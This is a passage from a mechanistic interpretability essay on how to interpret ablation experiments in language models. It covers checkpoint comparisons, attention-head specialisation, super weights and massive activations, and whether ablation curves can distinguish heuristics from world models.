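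If a researcher ablated only head 6 at every checkpoint, its importance would rise and then collapse, which could be mistaken for a change of mechanism. Choosing components by function at each checkpoint avoids this mistake. Heads do not always change roles, however. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept their role throughout training.

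Comparisons of ablation curves across checkpoints also depend on how the components are ranked. Suppose a network has ten components. Early in training, components 1 to 5 each add 2 to the logit difference. Late in training, components 6 to 10 do so instead. If the researcher ranks components separately at each checkpoint, both curves fall from 10 to 0 over the first five removals. If the researcher uses the final ranking for both, the early network's curve stays flat for five removals and then falls. The early network would then seem to have spare components, although the two networks are equally vulnerable to ablation.

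A fixed ranking is still useful because it shows when the final components became important. Nikankin and colleagues used a fixed set of neurons to track the growth of the final heuristics, and chose neurons again at each checkpoint to test whether heuristics drove accuracy at that point.

Choosing a layer once and using it at every checkpoint has similar risks. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured where in a network a concept had the most effect on the output. Between the first and last checkpoints, this location moved to later layers in six of seven models with one method of finding the concept and in all seven with another.

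### Heads that specialise

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), attention heads start out interchangeable and develop different functions during training, sometimes abruptly. This should affect interactions as well as single ablations. Two heads that can do the same job should have a negative interaction, which should shrink as they specialise. This would fit Xu's finding that the other heads in a layer gave some support early in training but almost none later.

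Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked specialisation by ablating heads at many checkpoints. They studied how Pythia models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the network's vectors for the shared word. The score is the R² when this distance is used to predict people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

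In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 paid more attention to the clarifying word as R² rose. At each of the model's 154 checkpoints, Rivière and Trott zeroed the weights that direct these heads' attention, in each head separately and then in both. Ablating head 1 did more harm early in training and ablating head 2 did more harm later, a pattern they call "passing the baton". Ablating both had a more consistent effect, and ablating two other heads in the same layer as controls did less damage. The target heads also mattered more than the controls when the weights were reset to their values after the first training step instead of to zero.

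Together with the intact network, these ablations provide the four measurements needed to calculate an interaction at every checkpoint. But contributions measured in R² should not be expected to add up, so a change in the interaction would be hard to interpret.

The effects were about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads. Rivière and Trott ablated its six strongest candidate heads and compared the effects with those of ablating matched heads from the same layers. By the final layers, the effects were indistinguishable at nearly every checkpoint. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model have overlapping functions, so specialisation need not remove redundancy.

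Different parts of a network specialise at different times. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) found that heads in layer 13 of Pythia-1.4B diverged sooner than those in layers 2 and 24. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found, in a theoretical model of attention, that redundant or poorly specialised heads can add persistent noise to the output. Removing such heads might improve performance.

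Researchers can also intervene during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which suppressing a form of attention that follows grammatical structure delayed the ability that normally appears after it. Suppressing a mechanism during training tests whether it helps a network learn something, while ablating it in a checkpoint tests whether the network uses it at that point.

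### When the starting point moves

A network's intact performance changes during training, so the same drop in logit difference can lower the probability of the correct answer by different amounts at different checkpoints. Suppose removing a component always lowers the logit difference by 2, and the intact logit difference is 1 at an early checkpoint and 5 at a late one. If there is only one other possible answer, the probability of the correct answer falls from 73 to 27 per cent at the early checkpoint, but only from 99 to 95 per cent at the late one. Judged by probability, the component seems to become much less important, although its contribution to the logit difference has not changed.

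Dividing by the intact score does not always solve this. If an ablation lowers R² from 0.05 to 0.03 at one checkpoint and from 0.15 to 0.12 at another, the absolute loss grows from 0.02 to 0.03 while the relative loss falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Rivière and Trott report both measures.

The direction of an ablation's effect can depend on the score before the ablation. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) tracked a quantity called ignition. At the final checkpoint, ablating an early block of attention lowered ignition from 0.977 to 0.181, and ablating one more attention layer raised it again. The rise was statistically significant for five different layers. Over five checkpoints, however, the extra ablation moved ignition part of the way towards an intermediate value, so it raised low scores and lowered high ones.

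## Can the shape of a curve tell heuristics from a world model?

To infer a network's mechanism from its ablation curve, a researcher has to make three assumptions:

1. A network that answers with separate heuristics loses performance gradually as components disappear.
2. A network that answers from a shared world model loses performance abruptly.
3. Every network does one or the other.

If the curve is gradual, assumption 2 rules out a world model, so by assumption 3 the network uses heuristics. If the curve is abrupt, assumption 1 rules out heuristics, so by assumption 3 the network uses a world model. Concluding from a gradual curve that a network uses heuristics therefore requires assuming that world models never fail gradually. All three assumptions can be false.

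### A world model spread over a hundred neurons

Suppose that 100 neurons together write the state of one Othello square into the residual stream, as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Each neuron writes a hundredth of the value, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Later components read only the sum. For a square in state "mine", the intact sum averages 1, and the errors partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.3. Removing k neurons lowers the average to 1 − k/100.

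The effect on the logit difference depends on how the readers use the sum. If twenty readers each add 0.5 times the sum to it, the logit difference averages 10 × (1 − k/100), a straight line from 10 to 0. A network of 100 separate heuristics that each add 0.1 has the same average curve and loses the same amount from each single removal.

The readers might instead respond only to whether the sum is positive or negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they get the square right this often:

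| Neurons left | Average sum | Standard deviation of the error | Square read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 99.96% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 99.1% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 95.2% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 63.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The curve now stays flat for a long time and then bends downwards, but no single neuron causes a sharp drop. In both versions, every answer that involves the square depends on one stored value. Removing neurons one by one never reveals this dependence, because no neuron holds more than a hundredth of the value.

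### Single weights that disable a language model

An abrupt curve is also weak evidence for a world model. Separate heuristics fail together if ablation removes a component they all depend on, and language models have components that nearly everything depends on.

In the most extreme example, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set just one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B to zero (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). They measured accuracy on seven tasks and perplexity on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

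| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 7.08 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 763.65 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 7.57 |

The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

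The result has largely held up. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights of five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. But when they zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, almost nothing happened. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance, although the second group of models may have critical weights elsewhere.

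Neurons can be just as critical. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when they added noise to the input. Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons in that order raised perplexity at least tenfold in each of 21 models. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400 and reduced scores on seven benchmarks to zero. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons in models of this size raised perplexity only gradually, so one network can produce a steep or a gradual curve, depending on which neurons are removed.

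For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity was 17.9 with the model intact, at most 18.5 with any one of the four removed, at most 24.9 with any three removed, and about 1.6 million with all four removed. The neurons seem redundant, although Qin and colleagues infer a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. If the neurons depended on one another, removing one would disable the rest. The four single removals raise the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by a total of 0.09, while the joint removal raises it by 11.4. Redundancy produces this large negative interaction because any one of the four is nearly sufficient.

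Two other studies found the same fragility in different units:

- Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, studied models that send each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing random experts left it at 8.71.
- Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight by its value multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to it. Zeroing about 1,500 weights, one in two million, brought LLaMA3.2-3B close to zero on most of the coding, maths and common-sense tests. Equally small sets chosen by size or by sensitivity alone did not have this effect.

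### Why these collapses are not evidence of a world model

A super weight is usually in the matrix through which an early MLP writes to the residual stream. It multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous value in one fixed dimension of a token's vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described such values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. LLaMA2-7B has up to four per input, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and the largest is about 10,000 times the typical activation.

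Setting these four activations to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent and made perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values over 100 other texts left accuracy at 68.94 per cent and perplexity unchanged at 5.47.

This comparison shows why the collapse is irrelevant to world models. A representation of a board has to change with the board, and a representation of a sum has to change with the numbers. If a researcher can replace an activation with its average without hurting performance, the network is using it as a constant that later layers rely on, not to represent anything about the current input.

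Much of the constant's effect is on attention. A head must distribute all of its attention over the available tokens, and many heads put most of it on the tokens with massive activations, called attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that removing one MLP's output at the first token prevented sinks from forming in LLaMA3 8B. Su and colleagues likewise attribute the damage in their models to the collapse of the sinks.

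Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that changes to the architecture could suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. They also conclude that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of transformer design, above all because current models normalise the input to each block.

The explanation is incomplete. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation it creates, average accuracy recovered only to 50.1 per cent, so the weight also acts in other ways. The weights that Datta and colleagues found are mostly in the last layers, and removing them may damage the model for a different reason. Some of the damaged models wrote fluently but gave wrong answers, such as one that divided $20 among three siblings instead of four.

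Llama 3 8B is the most useful case because Nikankin and colleagues found that it does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed three of its weights, its score on a four-option science test fell from 80.8 to 25.1 per cent, which is chance. An ablation curve for arithmetic that included those weights would almost certainly have shown a sharp drop, even though the model was using heuristics.

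### How much a curve is worth as evidence

The curve depends on whether a few components carry something that every answer needs, which is a separate matter from what those components do. This gives four cases:

| | A few components are essential | Many components each carry a small share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heuristics | Abrupt: all the rules need the heads that copy the numbers, or a super weight | Gradual: network A |
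| Shared world model | Abrupt: network B, with its single writer | Gradual: the square written by 100 neurons |

The table's rows separate heuristics from world models, but the shape of the curve only distinguishes its columns. Real networks are even harder to classify. In every case, residual connections tend to smooth the curve and substitutes can delay a drop. Othello-GPT also belongs in both rows, because many rules write to and read from one board representation.

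A curve can still be weak evidence. It supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis:

odds after seeing the curve = odds before × P(curve | heuristics) / P(curve | world model).

Suppose that 90 per cent of networks with heuristics fail gradually, and so do 60 per cent of networks with a world model. Starting from even odds, a gradual curve raises the probability of heuristics only from 50 to 60 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent and 40 per cent fail abruptly, so an abrupt curve raises the probability of a world model from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the researcher removes a super weight early on, both kinds of network collapse almost every time, and the curve provides almost no evidence.

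These percentages are invented, and no one knows the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would need many networks whose mechanism they had identified in some other way.

### Deleting a variable instead of its neurons

The most direct remedy is to remove the supposed variable itself. In the example of the 100 neurons, all of them write along the same direction in the residual stream. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, h is the network's internal vector and m is the average of h·d over many inputs, a researcher can replace h with

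h′ = h − (h·d − m) d.

This fixes the variable at its average and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If "mine" and "yours" are equally common, m is 0, and the logit difference falls from 10 to 0 in one step. The result is the same whether one neuron wrote the variable or 100 did. In a network whose heuristics work directly from the list of moves, the same deletion should do little harm.

The variable must be one the network has computed, such as the colour of a disc after several captures. If it is only a copy of the input, like the operand helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted, heuristics would also depend on it.

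The variable must also differ from the answer. Close to the output, the lead of 158 over 168 is itself a direction, so deleting it removes the lead in any network. The deletion must therefore happen earlier, using a direction that a probe has learned from the state of the board or the sum.

If the deletion doesn't hurt performance, the network may have a second copy of the variable. A good check is to train a new probe on what remains, as Singh and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

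### Which inputs suffer

Ablations also differ in which inputs they affect. Removing one heuristic should hurt performance on the prompts that heuristic covers. Removing a shared variable should hurt performance on all the prompts that need it, but not on unrelated tasks. Removing a general-purpose part should hurt performance on everything, including ordinary text.

A researcher who finds a cliff in arithmetic performance should also measure perplexity on ordinary text with the same components removed. If perplexity has risen sharply, the cliff is not evidence about arithmetic in particular.

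General damage can look selective, so this comparison needs care. When Su and colleagues removed the three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent, while its accuracy on an easy science test fell only from 79.5 to 76.1 per cent. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that the experts contain a model of mathematics.

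Answer length probably explains part of the difference. Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 30 to 19 per cent. But its average score on five difficult benchmarks, where it writes long chains of reasoning, fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Small errors at each step can ruin a long answer while barely affecting a choice among four options. The tasks being compared should therefore have answers of similar length, or the researcher should score single tokens by logit difference.

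### Which components interact

Interactions between supposed writers and readers can also separate the cases, even when many neurons share the writing. In the 100-neuron network, the interaction between one writer and one reader is only 0.005, which is too small to measure. Interactions between groups are much easier to measure. Removing 50 writers or ten of the twenty readers lowers the logit difference by 5, and removing both groups lowers it by 7.5, so the interaction is 5 + 5 − 7.5 = +2.5.

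A positive interaction alone does not show that the variable is shared, because a heuristic can have a writer and a reader of its own. Suppose a second network has twenty separate chains, each with one writer and one reader that together add 0.5. Here the interaction depends on which groups the researcher chooses:

| Groups removed | Shared variable | Twenty separate chains |
|---|---|---|
| Half the writers and the readers that match them | +2.5 | +5 |
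| Half the writers and the other readers | +2.5 | 0 |

When writers and readers share a variable, every group of writers interacts with every group of readers, so the researcher can choose the readers at random, but when they form separate chains, the interaction disappears if the groups do not match. Researchers do not know in advance which components match in a real network, but they could repeat the test with many random groups to see whether the interaction is stable or varies widely.

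A general-purpose part would also interact with every group of readers. Mean ablation would help rule this out if the average covers many kinds of input.

### Networks with a known mechanism

None of these tests has a known error rate. The best way to estimate one is to run the tests on networks whose mechanism is certain, such as the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues used. A compiler could produce networks for all four cases in the table. One program would answer from separate rules and another from a stored state, and each would have two versions, one with a few essential components and one with many. A test that could not sort these four networks would probably not work on a language model.

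Success on a compiled network would be less conclusive than failure. Such a network has no super weights or self-repair unless someone adds them, so a test that works there may still fail on a trained model. Small trained networks that researchers have already reverse-engineered, such as the one for modular addition, are a useful intermediate step. The modular addition network is also a reason to be careful about separating heuristics from world models, since its general method is itself a sum of parallel calculations.

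### Do the two hypotheses exclude each other?

Philosophers have questioned the third assumption, that a network uses either heuristics or a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view that language models only match superficial statistical patterns in text. Finding heuristics would fit this view well, and finding a world model would refute it.

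Beckmann and Queloz argue that mechanisms of understanding coexist with simple heuristics in the same model, so the useful question is which mechanism performs a given task. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A network may have a single internal feature for the many ways of referring to one thing, represent facts and track how they change, or have found a compact principle that connects many facts. The second kind is closest to a world model.

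If they are right, an ablation curve for one task gives little information about the rest of the network. An average over several tasks may also combine a sharp drop from one mechanism with a gradual decline from another.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Pure memorisation does not qualify. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 arguably meets the test for a regularity, though a very narrow one.

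Freeborn proposes that deep networks often have a "fractured" understanding, made up of fragments that are each reliable in a limited area, with few general principles uniting them. If so, "a bag of heuristics" and "a fragmented world model" could both describe the same network.

I think the hypotheses still conflict over a narrower, causal question about how much of a particular answer depends on a stored state. The dependence can also be partial. If deleting the stored state lowers a logit difference from 10 to 3, about 70 per cent of the answer depended on it, and the remaining 30 per cent came from heuristics that bypass it, a second copy of the state, or self-repair.
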